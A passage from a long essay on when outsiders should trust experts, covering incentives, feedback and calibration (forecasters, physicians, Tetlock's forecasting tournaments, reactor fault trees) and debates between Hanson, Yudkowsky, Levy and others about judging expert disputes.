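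The calculation works the other way for people who suffer only if they miss a danger. Suppose an inspector who fears blame condemns 95% of unsafe bridges and 70% of safe ones. His condemning a bridge is weak evidence that it is unsafe, because he is less than 1.4 times as likely to condemn an unsafe bridge as a safe one. His passing a bridge is stronger evidence that it is safe, because he passes 30% of safe bridges and only 5% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 6 to 1.

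Outsiders need to know which way experts' incentives push them before they can correct for those incentives, and an expert often has more than one. A scientist who criticizes her employer's product may be risking her job, but she may also be hoping to sell a book or work for a rival. If she gains more from the attention than she loses by speaking out, her warning isn't testimony against her interest. Outsiders who are unsure whether she gains or loses overall should give her warning less of the extra weight that such testimony would deserve.

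She should also be careful with the percentages, because in these examples we assumed how often the experts call dangerous products "safe." A real outsider could estimate that only from cases in which somebody later found out whether the product was dangerous. Without such cases, she may be able to tell which way the experts lean, but she can only guess how far.

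## Feedback: whether anyone finds out who was right

When somebody finds out whether a product was dangerous, the experts who judged it can correct their methods, and their clients can decide whom to consult next time. Feedback doesn't always have both effects.

If a newspaper collected forecasts from a hundred economists, kept them secret and published the scores ten years later, readers would know whom to believe, even though the economists had learned nothing in the meantime. A nurse may learn to recognize a dangerous fever by watching what happens to her patients, but if nobody records her guesses, a stranger can't tell her from a colleague who has learned nothing.

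People can also receive feedback and feel as sure as before. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt he could tell how each candidate would do (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). Even so, the army could have used the results to decide how much weight to give his impressions.

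Choosing experts by their results requires a longer record than one might expect. Suppose a client wants to know whether a forecaster can predict the economy's direction 60% of the time or is only guessing and right half the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that she is skilled by 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.8. Six correct forecasts out of ten therefore favour skill by only 1.2 to 1. Sixty out of 100 favour it by about 7.5 to 1, but collecting that many would take a century at one forecast a year. If 1,000 people simply guess, about 55 of them will get at least eight of their first ten forecasts right, so a client who relies on short records may well hire a lucky guesser.

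### Where experience teaches

By the early 1990s, some researchers admired experts and others thought little of them. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that the two groups had studied different professions. Those who looked at physicists and similar experts were impressed, and those who looked at clinical psychologists were not. Kahneman and Klein list the professions in his review:

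| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, grain inspectors, livestock judges, soil judges | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

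The experts in the first column mostly judge things, while those in the second mostly judge what people will do. Experts also did better when similar problems recurred, when what they were judging stayed the same while they studied it, and when they learned how their judgments turned out.

Pay doesn't explain the difference, since a stockbroker usually has more money at stake in his judgments than a soil judge does. Shanteau's comparison can't show that feedback explains it either, because the professions with good feedback also tend to have easier problems. It is also hard to decide who performs well. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some researchers identify experts by asking their peers. In a field where nobody checks the answers, that method may pick out people who are good at agreeing with their colleagues.

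Klein had spent much of his career studying experts he admired, such as fire crew commanders, while Kahneman had mostly documented mistakes. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The expert must work somewhere regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and must have had enough practice to learn those signs, with quick, clear results.

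Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could recognize babies who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers took them through particular cases and found a set of signs, some of them not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Anyone who judged these nurses by the arguments they could give would have trusted them too little.

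Kahneman and Klein think that shares don't meet the first condition, because their prices already reflect any useful public information. A trader can therefore see results every day for thirty years and have nothing to learn from them.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

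Most professionals have skill at some of their tasks and little at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. She may not notice where her skill ends, because a baseless hunch can feel like a sound one. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 30 sets of test results to experienced clinicians, trainees and secretaries, and asked which patients had brain damage. All three groups were right about 65 to 70% of the time, as Plous reports in *Overconfidence*, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

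These two conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also reason from theory. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century away without ever having had feedback on a forecast that far ahead, because others have tested the same theory on thousands of nearer events. So if nobody has checked an expert's answers to a particular question, an outsider should also ask whether anybody has checked the theory behind them.

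### Rain and pneumonia

Weather forecasters get about as much feedback as any profession. In the evening they say how likely rain is the next day, and by the next evening they know whether it rained. Their record is usually measured by its *calibration*, meaning how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she says 70%, and likewise for every other probability she states.

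A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on 24 days out of 100, someone who says 24% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 80% on 20 of the 100 days, with rain on 16 of them, and 10% on the other 80, with rain on eight. She is just as well calibrated, but she can also tell wet days from dry ones, which is called *discrimination*.

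*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Plous presents later data in which their forecasts of rain and snow were almost perfectly calibrated. He compares them with the physicians in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981), who greatly overestimated how many outpatients with possible pneumonia actually had it. According to a book's summary quoted in the Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters said 90%, but only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when physicians said 90%.

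Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the physicians knew which symptoms were better signs of pneumonia and seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was. So a high figure from one of them was still useful to a colleague deciding which patients to worry about. Someone with the clinic's records could have corrected the figures, reading "90%" as "15%", but a patient who had only the doctor's word could not.

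Physicians and forecasters differ in more than feedback. A doctor has a reason to lean towards diagnosing pneumonia, because missing a case could kill the patient, while a forecaster has no comparable reason to lean towards predicting rain. But there is more direct evidence that poor feedback was part of the problem. *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) found that physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. They came to look for the symptoms common among the cases their X-rays had found, although the symptoms common among all cases were better predictors.

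In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 1,000 patients with a cough have pneumonia. Fifty of those 100 have a fever, as do 50 of the other 900. The doctors X-ray only the 100 patients with a fever and find 50 cases. They conclude that pneumonia always brings a fever, and they send the 50 pneumonia patients without one home undiagnosed. The next year, this conclusion gives them even more reason to X-ray only feverish patients. Unless someone X-rays the others, the doctors will grow more confident in their mistake over thirty years of practice.

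Four decades later, doctors still overestimated the probability of a diagnosis. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American practitioners, mostly physicians, about written cases. One case described a 35-year-old smoker with a fever and a productive cough.

| Stage | Typical estimate of pneumonia | Range the evidence supported |
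|---|---|---|
| Before an X-ray | 80% | 25–42% |
| After a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| After a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |

Most of the error was in practitioners' estimates before the X-ray, which were much too high. After a negative result, they adjusted their odds by about the right factor. Experience didn't help, since doctors still in training typically estimated 80% before the X-ray and fully trained doctors typically estimated 85%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reported the same tendency to overestimate among 414 family doctors in Istanbul, in all six scenarios.

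Treatment may help hide the mistake. Almost three-quarters of the practitioners Morgan and colleagues surveyed would prescribe antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. If the patient gets better, the doctor can credit the antibiotics, although a patient who never had pneumonia would probably have got better without them.

### Political forecasts

Political experts get even worse feedback. A pundit who calls a regime fragile can keep calling it fragile if it hasn't fallen five years later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked such people for predictions that could be checked, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether there would be open war in Korea. Over many years, he collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who all remained anonymous. He then measured the experts' calibration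 and discrimination.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that, on average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. The experts' style of thinking explained who did well, rather than their qualifications, politics or access to classified information. The "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible, did worse than chance. The "foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "maybe" and "however", did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule.

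The better-known experts were not better forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on the study, Tetlock reported that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Fame may have spoiled their judgment, or television producers may prefer guests who are sure of themselves, as hedgehogs usually are more than foxes. Either way, anyone who picked experts by how often they appeared in the news would have tended to pick overconfident ones.

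Kahneman and Klein think Tetlock's experts failed because long-range political forecasting is "simply impossible". They argue that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. But "impossible" seems too strong for the questions Tetlock asked. Formal statistical models beat all his experts, which they could hardly have done if the past had offered no guide.

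Later tournaments showed that people could do better too, at least over shorter periods. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a contest in which five teams forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team signed up 2,400 volunteers, tested ways to improve their forecasts, and won easily. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that about an hour's training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that people did better in teams than alone. Statisticians on the project improved the results further by combining forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

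The project also picked the best 2% of its forecasters each year and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year. If the rankings had been due to luck, only about 2% would have kept it, so a year of scored questions was enough to identify skilled people. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) lists superforecasters with bridge players and weather forecasters as the rare people whose confidence matches their accuracy.

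But the organizers chose questions with clear answers, most of which were known within a year. They could not have trained anyone this way to predict what the world will look like in 2050.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested much longer-range forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecast period lengthened.

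Experts can know something useful about some events decades away. Building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, which may be why specialists could predict it better. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and faster-moving events are probably harder to predict. Feedback that arrives after 25 years also does little to teach the forecaster, who may have retired. It mainly helps the next generation learn which kinds of specialist are worth asking.

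### Accidents nobody has seen

Some events are so rare that even 25 years of waiting would do little to show who was right about them. Car accidents happen often enough to count, but Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that even with plentiful statistics, people have to use judgment at some point. They have to rely on it much more for an accident that has never happened.

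Plous writes that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, NASA officially estimated the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches. If a critic had put the risk at 1 in 100, the first 24 missions would have given almost no help in deciding between the two estimates. Even if the critic was right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would go safely, so their success favoured NASA's estimate by less than 1.3 to 1. The explosion then favoured the critic's by 1,000 to 1. People who badly underestimate a small risk can look right for years before a disaster shows they were wrong.

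NASA could never have confirmed its figure of 1 in 100,000 by counting launches. It would have needed about 300,000 launches in a row without a disaster to say with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher.

Engineers who design nuclear reactors have the same problem, so they estimate the risk of a meltdown from how often the reactor's parts fail. The American government's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975, made this method well known. Analysts begin with something that could start an accident, such as a power cut, and list the sequences of failures that could then lead to a meltdown. They use data from tests and ordinary use to estimate how likely each failure is, multiply the probabilities within each sequence, and add up the results.

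Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years and then needs at least one of three backup generators to keep its fuel cool. Technicians have tested such generators thousands of times, and one start in 100 fails. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all cooling is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or once in ten million years. Nobody has seen this accident, but every number in the calculation comes from things people have seen many times.

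The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. They may stand in the same basement, use fuel from the same tank or depend on the same careless mechanic. If one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood or other shared cause that disables all three, the yearly chance of losing cooling becomes about 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. That is a thousand times the first estimate, although each generator's chance of failing has hardly changed.

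Something like this happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material sealing a gap around some cables. The fire spread along the cables and disabled several safety systems, including one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators managed to cool the reactor another way.

Analysts allow for shared causes. But testing each generator separately gives them little information about how often all three would fail together, so they get the least feedback on this part of the estimate, which may matter most.

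Analysts may also miss a path to meltdown. If the paths they list add up to one meltdown in 100,000 years, and a path they missed adds one in 5,000 years, the true risk is about 21 times their estimate. Spending years refining the figures for the listed paths would barely reduce that error.

People tend not to notice such gaps. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. They should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but attributed only 14%. Car mechanics made much the same mistake.

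Engineers can still use the method to find a design's weak points, such as three generators in one basement, and to compare designs. But an outsider should be wary of treating the final figure like a weather forecaster's 10%. The forecaster's figure is based on thousands of past days, while nobody has checked the analysts' list of paths against a large number of meltdowns.

A single accident doesn't necessarily refute such a figure, either. Two months before the Chernobyl disaster, a Ukrainian minister put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". If he meant the risk for one reactor, 400 such reactors would average one meltdown every 25 years, so one soon after he spoke would be unlucky but not wildly improbable.

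### Rewards need feedback, but feedback can do without rewards

Nobody can pay for accuracy without a way to check it. The village could offer its geologist a bonus for an accurate forecast because everyone would know by spring whether the slope had slid. If nobody could ever find out, the village could pay her only for something else, such as a thorough report or agreement with a second geologist.

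When an event is rare, forecasters gain little by estimating its probability accurately, even if everyone would notice the event. Say the geologist believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole mountain will collapse this year, and the village fines her £10,000 for each point of her Brier score. If she carelessly reports 1 in 1,000 instead, her expected fine rises by less than a penny. She has practically no financial reason to get the figure right, although the difference could decide whether the villagers should move.

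Feedback, by contrast, can make people accurate without any special payment. The nurses learned because they saw which babies fell ill, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone paid them for each correct hunch. Tetlock's volunteers got the same small payment however good their forecasts were, but they saw their scores and rankings, and many must have cared about them. Weather forecasters have colleagues and a public who notice when they are wrong. These are rewards of a kind, but they cost almost nothing, and they exist only because somebody keeps track of the results.

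An outsider who checks only whether experts earn more for being right will therefore misjudge many of them, and would dismiss the nurses. She should first ask whether and how often the experts find out they were wrong, and whether anyone else does. If nobody finds out, a large salary is no reason to trust them, because their employer can't tell whether they are earning it.

The people who use expert advice also have to care about the results. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician in the American army, discovered that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. According to Gardner and Tetlock, he was told that the commanding general already knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes."

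## Whether weak experts make the outsider trustworthy

Arrow found that the army's month-long forecasts were worthless, but that didn't make anyone else's forecasts better. Under the license premise, an outsider can go from "the experts are unreliable" to "I can rely on my own view" only if she is careful, so she needs a way to tell whether she is careful enough.

Suppose again that she thinks her reasons favour a claim 4 to 1, and that experts who are right 60% of the time reject it. She should then be 73% confident in the claim, but only if her reasons are as good as she thinks.

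| What her reasons are really worth | Probability if the experts count 1.5 to 1 against | Probability if the experts count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 57% | 67% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 44% | 55% |
| Nothing | 40% | 50% |

If the outsider's reasons favor the claim by only 1.2 to 1, she should think it slightly more likely false than true, even though the experts are weak.

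She usually won't know which row she is in. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be a good judge, whose reasons count 4 to 1, or a poor one, whose reasons count 1.2 to 1. A good judge reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time and a poor one about 55%, so she should expect to be right about 67% of the time. Her reasons then count about 2 to 1, and she ends at 58%.

She could narrow this down by checking 100 earlier conclusions that she felt equally sure of, though few people keep such a list. If 80 were right, her 4 to 1 is reasonable. If only 55 were right, she should use 1.2 to 1.

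### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, argues in *Why Be Contrarian?* that *Inadequate Equilibria* doesn't close this gap. He picks out three things that Yudkowsky says his readers can realistically hope to do:

- make a substantial improvement to human knowledge, at most twice in a lifetime and after years of work
- find a solution to a problem of their own that beats the best available advice, about once a year
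- pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts, many times

Hanson thinks few people would deny that a reader might make a rare discovery. Most of the book is about solving one's own problems, and he considers that part excellent. But readers will most often need to pick a side in a dispute, and he thinks Yudkowsky largely fails to explain why they should expect to pick correctly.

Broken institutions do explain why people can solve some of their own problems better than official advisers can. Experts have to compete by their profession's standards, which may not reward helping a particular client, and people who act directly can avoid this problem. For example, a driver can often do better with a GPS than by following road signs, because the officials who put up the signs want to please residents who would like less traffic. Hanson also thinks that doctors recommend treatment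 too often, and that investment advisers recommend picking investments when a cheap index fund would do better.

But the driver doesn't have to disagree with anyone, since the officials may also know that her route is quicker. If two traffic engineers disagree about why the road is congested, her success with the GPS is no reason to think she can tell which of them is right. Hanson therefore calls *Inadequate Equilibria* "two disconnected books", a larger one about institutions and a smaller one about disagreement.

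Suppose both engineers work for the same badly run department and each is right 60% of the time. One says a new junction will reduce delays, and the other says it won't. Each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, in opposite directions, so they cancel out. If the driver learns that the department is even worse than she thought, she might lower her estimate of each engineer's accuracy to 55%, but their opinions would still cancel out, leaving her 50% confident that the junction will reduce delays.

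She can do better if she knows that the department's incentives push its engineers in one direction. The company experts in the earlier example called 90% of safe products safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. Two of them judging independently are therefore more likely to disagree about an unsafe product than a safe one, by a ratio of 0.2 × 0.8 to 0.1 × 0.9, or 16 to 9. If they disagree, someone who had put the chance that the product is unsafe at 50% should raise it to 64%. So a fault in an institution can help an outsider pick a side if it affects the two sides differently.

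Hanson accepts a version of this. If most people are reluctant to contradict high-status experts, those willing to may be right more often. But he points out that this mainly supports siding with low-status experts against high-status ones, while Yudkowsky's advice often seems to favour the high-status side.

Hanson also notes that acting directly can't explain an advantage in work that has to go through institutions. Yudkowsky expected the research institute he helped found to do better than universities on certain problems, because it relied on individual donations and its staff didn't have to chase publications. That arrangement may well remove a bad incentive, but the staff still have to please their donors.

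Yudkowsky answers that choosing an expert takes far less work than becoming one. He compares it to predicting which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. This is true, but someone who bets on runners can look up their earlier times and will know by the evening whether she was right. Many disputes between experts never produce a result that shows who was right.

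Hanson argues that a reader has good reason to pick a side only if she is better than the disputing experts at judging how far to trust her own reasoning. Being better at this than the general public isn't enough. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn this skill, and mentions his own study of probability and his practice at giving up beliefs he had invested in. Hanson replies that these might be signs of good judgment, but Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people who show them judge disputes better, or better by a large enough margin.

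Yudkowsky might also say that he and his readers care more about the truth than the people they disagree with. Hanson suspects that this is what he really believes, and observes that people on many sides of many disputes say the same. Some of them must be right, but an outsider can't tell from her own belief whether she is one of them.

### Choosing between experts

The outsider might be able to work out which expert to believe even if she can't answer the question herself. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are meant to help her do this without understanding everything the experts say. Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which a layperson can't check, from "exoteric" ones, which she can. For example, a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens at the predicted time.

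Goldman makes a similar distinction about arguments. Sometimes a listener can see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. More often she can only infer which expert knows more from how they argue, for instance from whether one has an answer to every objection. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of greater knowledge, because a good coach can teach them.

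Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He argues that a layperson needs expertise to use any of the five kinds of evidence reliably in a serious dispute. A well-prepared industry spokesman can beat a real scientist in a debate. Agreement among scientists counts for more if they are suitably independent. But scientists have to trust one another's work all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell healthy trust from herding. Both sides in the climate change dispute can produce people with impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of financial motives.

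Track records have a similar problem. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To learn whether her mechanic replaces pads too often, she would need to compare many drivers with similar cars and habits.

Levy also gives a good reason to expect laypeople to have trouble choosing between experts who disagree. When the evidence about experts is easy to use, people use it and the dispute ends, so the disputes that continue are mostly those in which such evidence doesn't settle the matter for laypeople. Someone who has always chosen her mechanics well may therefore do much worse at choosing between epidemiologists.

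This applies less to disputes that few people have followed. An outsider may be the first layperson to look up what two groups of economists predicted, and she doesn't need a degree to see whether inflation rose. But she still has to decide whether inflation is a fair test of the theory, as Yudkowsky's defenders and Barnett found when they argued about Japan.

Levy doesn't deny that people use Goldman's evidence and can gain knowledge from it. He thinks they start with sources they already trust and use the evidence to find new ones. If a woman trusts a good doctor, she can find a good specialist by asking him. If she trusts a quack, the same method will lead her to another quack, and it will seem just as reasonable to her.

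The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes the hardest subjects of this kind as "cognitive islands", where only experts can recognize expertise. Someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic has got the car going, but a novice has no comparable test for a moral adviser or an art critic, and can't test them through a neighbouring subject either. Nguyen thinks a novice still has some ways of finding a good expert. But if her judgment is slightly poor, she may choose a poor teacher, whose lessons make her judgment worse and lead her to choose an even poorer teacher next time. Even if she learns that the official experts are bad, she has to use the same poor judgment to replace them.

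Some outsiders are experts in another field. A physicist who has spent his life solving hard problems may feel entitled to correct economists. Nathan Ballantyne calls this "epistemic trespassing". As Levy reports, Ballantyne accepts that trespassers can sometimes defend themselves by showing that their skills apply in the new field. For example, a statistician may be right about a mistake in a medical trial without knowing much medicine. But a trespasser may know too little about the new field to tell whether her skills apply.

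It can even be hard to tell who is an outsider. Many climate scientists are physicists, so a physicist who disputes the causes of climate change is not clearly an outsider.

Levy argues that laypeople who settle disputes between experts have the trespasser's problem in a worse form, because they lack expertise in any relevant field. He makes an exception for trespassers when there are clear signs that a field is corrupt, such as a bad record across the whole field. Such signs seem a good reason to stop deferring to the field, but finding them doesn't give a trespasser any expertise in its subject.

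### "How are you better?"

Lewis asks people who reject experts because of their faults why those faults make an outsider trustworthy, and he thinks most critics can't answer. Suppose an outsider shows that economists make poor predictions. Unless her own are better, she has only shown that they have no advantage over her in prediction, and they still know more economics. If she says that politics distorts their judgment, she has to explain why it doesn't distort hers.

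In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He offers this as a reason to doubt arguments that rely on expert opinion. But it also gives a novice reason to doubt her own opinion, so it can't show that she should prefer her opinion to the experts'.

Some faults affect only the experts, but even allowing for those faults, the experts may still be more trustworthy than the outsider. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works whether or not it does, but that evidence is easier to get if the drug works. Lewis thinks that true findings were over-represented even in psychology before its failed replications became notorious.

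Suppose, for example, that one in ten of psychologists' hypotheses is true, and that journals publish 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Of every 100 hypotheses, they publish eight true ones and 18 false ones, so a published finding has only a 31% chance of being true. An outsider would be right to distrust it, but if she picks a hypothesis from the original 100 because she likes the sound of it, she has a 10% chance of being right.

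If an outsider shows that one group of experts is worse than she is, Lewis tells her to look for the next best group. Someone who decides that academic philosophers are hopeless on consciousness can ask intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it for years. If they don't share her view either, she should still doubt it. This advice would have worked well in the case of Japan.

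Lewis also asks for the dissenters' own record. He has looked at people known for being correct contrarians, and they remind him of venture capitalists, because their bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but most still fail. Suppose 5% of the ideas that experts reject are true, but 20% of the rejected ideas that a particular contrarian supports are. When she supports a new one, other people should consider it four times as likely to be true as they otherwise would, and perhaps pay for some research, but both they and she should still expect it to be false.

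A contrarian who counts all her judgments together can easily overlook how often she is wrong when she disagrees with the experts. Suppose she was right in 88 of 100 judgments. She agreed with the experts on 90 questions and was right 85 times, but she was right on only three of the ten where she disagreed. Her overall record is excellent, but only her record on those ten is a guide to how she will do the next time she disagrees.

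Lewis gives only his impression of contrarians and doesn't count how often anyone was right or wrong. His method also requires more independent judgment than it seems to. The person using it has to decide which group of experts is next best, and Lewis admits that this can involve looking closely at the subject. If nobody else has studied the question, he suggests that she consult experts in more distant fields, or ask whether many equally reasonable people would agree with her if they looked into it.

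### Judging one's own judgment

The outsider began by deciding that an institution is unreliable. At the end of his *Book Review*, Alexander asks whether she can trust that judgment. If she needs a reason to trust it, she needs another reason to trust that reason, and so on forever.

The strong version of premise 2 is especially vulnerable to this problem. Nobody rewards an outsider for being right about central bankers' incentives, and usually nobody checks whether she is. If unrewarded opinions carry no weight, then her opinion that the bank's opinions carry no weight has none either. The weak version avoids this contradiction because it only requires her to look for evidence of competence, in herself as well as in the bankers.

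Yudkowsky advises people to worry less about this question and spend most of their time on the subject itself, such as interest rates or the chemistry of fats. They should spend less than half their time considering how reliable the authorities and they themselves are, and be as hard on their own failings as on other people's. He thinks they should ask even less often how well they judge reliability, and that such questions don't call for any special skill. He also says they should let someone else decide whom to trust if they have strong evidence about that particular person, rather than a general rule about humility, that he or she is better at it.

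The advice to concentrate on the subject is sensible, because an outsider who knows nothing about interest rates won't make up for it by studying her own biases. But Alexander complains in his review that the rest of the advice is too vague to help people who have gone wrong. He describes three psychiatric patients who each believed he was Jesus Christ and could see that the other two were deluded. Alexander imagines one of them explaining that his case is different, because an archangel told him who he was, while his rival had only seen a dove. This man has compared his own reliability with other people's, as Yudkowsky recommends, and concluded that he is Jesus.

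Yudkowsky replies to this kind of example, in a passage Hanson's essay quotes, that people who are awake can know they are awake, even though people who are dreaming don't know they are dreaming. He is right, so the existence of deluded people doesn't oblige everyone to doubt everything. But his reply doesn't help someone who is unsure whether she is deluded. Alexander compares the advice to a book, in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett, that tells its readers to buy lots of shares because they are brilliant investors.

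A more practical approach is to ask how often people in the outsider's position have been right. Yudkowsky distrusts this "outside view" in new situations, where it may be unclear which past cases are similar. Another *Book Review*, on the Bayesian Investor blog, prefers Tetlock's advice to look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique, then combine what they suggest with the details. An outsider who did this might start from the success rate of amateurs who reject a field's main conclusions, which is presumably very low, then ask what sets her apart from them. The reviewer thinks she should have decent evidence that her skills are above average, but that plenty of people have such evidence.

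The regress doesn't favour deference, because a person who defers must first decide whom to defer to, and can ask the same question about that decision. Everybody has to start by trusting some judgment they haven't justified. Doing so is less dangerous when they will later find out if the judgment was wrong.

Yudkowsky once let that happen. Physicists were searching for the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted, and had already ruled out 90% of the range of possible masses. He bet $25 at even odds that they would never find it. Attacks he had read on string theory had left him unsure that modern theorists could predict a new kind of particle. Assuming every mass in the range was equally likely, the bet was fair only if the theorists had started with about a 91% chance of being right, and he thought their chance was lower. The physicists found the particle in the remaining 10%.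 Yudkowsky paid, decided he had underrated theoretical physics, and stopped making bets like that.

Opinions about institutions rarely get such a clean test, and Yudkowsky warns that a careless person will find every institution inadequate. Suppose that one institution in ten is badly wrong about a given question. An outsider with a good imagination can tell a persuasive story about bad incentives for 90% of the badly wrong institutions, but also for 60% of the sound ones. If she tells such a story about a new institution, the chance that it is badly wrong rises only from 10% to 14%.

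She can improve on this by asking what else would be true if the story were true. Yudkowsky considers the cynical explanation that babies died on the American nutrient fluid because parents don't really care much about newborns. If so, few parents would have gone to great trouble to save their babies. But some drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven in Boston and take it home to another state, so he rejected the explanation.

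### What can support an outsider

An outsider can avoid much of this if she can test her idea cheaply. Yudkowsky could test his lamps this way because they cost far less than spending every winter abroad. His dandruff is a simpler example. A dermatologist diagnosed eczema and prescribed a cream, which didn't work. Eight years later, Yudkowsky read that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered a strong antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and could soon wear dark shirts. He didn't need to be a better doctor than the dermatologist, because he knew the cream had failed and trying something else cost little.

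Another time, his girlfriend had a headache and saw asymmetrical blobs of colour. He had read about brain damage, feared a stroke, and worried that nobody in the emergency room seemed concerned. She was having her first migraine. In both cases he had doubted the professionals after some reading, and only the outcome showed when he was right.

The shampoo cleared up his dandruff, which was better evidence for the shampoo than for the theory about the fungus. And many ideas can't be tried cheaply. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced he needed a time-share, and his family talked him out of it every time. The only way he could have tested the salesman's claims was to buy one.

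An outsider can also rely on an argument if she can check every step. A mathematician who receives a proof from a stranger doesn't have to compare the stranger's ability with anyone else's. Outside mathematics, small doubts accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the steps are independent, an argument with four steps has a 92% chance of being entirely right, while one with 20 steps has only a 67% chance. The outsider may also check every step correctly but not notice that the argument omits something important. Lewis's economics student, for example, can follow the argument against the minimum wage but may not know what it leaves out.

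A record of related predictions helps if the outsider made them before she knew the answers and the record includes her failures. If she has no record, *Evaluating expertise* suggests looking at how a person works, not only at how often they have been right. She might consider several explanations and change her mind when the evidence changes, as Tetlock's foxes did. But we know that such habits go with accuracy only because Tetlock scored thousands of forecasts, and we can't be sure that they help on questions very different from his. Kahneman and Klein found that professionals often fail to notice where their skill ends, and an outsider is unlikely to do better.

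Finally, the outsider may discover that insiders privately agree with her, as a reader who doubted a famous psychology experiment might have done. That is good support, but she is then agreeing with experts rather than overruling them. The support she finds also depends on whom she asks. If 5% of a profession of 10,000 people will sympathize with almost any critic, a critic can receive 500 encouraging letters.

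When insiders haven't heard an outsider's argument, she can pay one of them to listen. Lewis relays a proposal that a contrarian and a sceptic agree on an expert and ask them to read the contrarian's work for a fee. The sceptic pays if the work substantially changes the expert's mind, and otherwise the contrarian pays. An outsider who won't risk the fee probably doesn't think her argument is as strong as she says.

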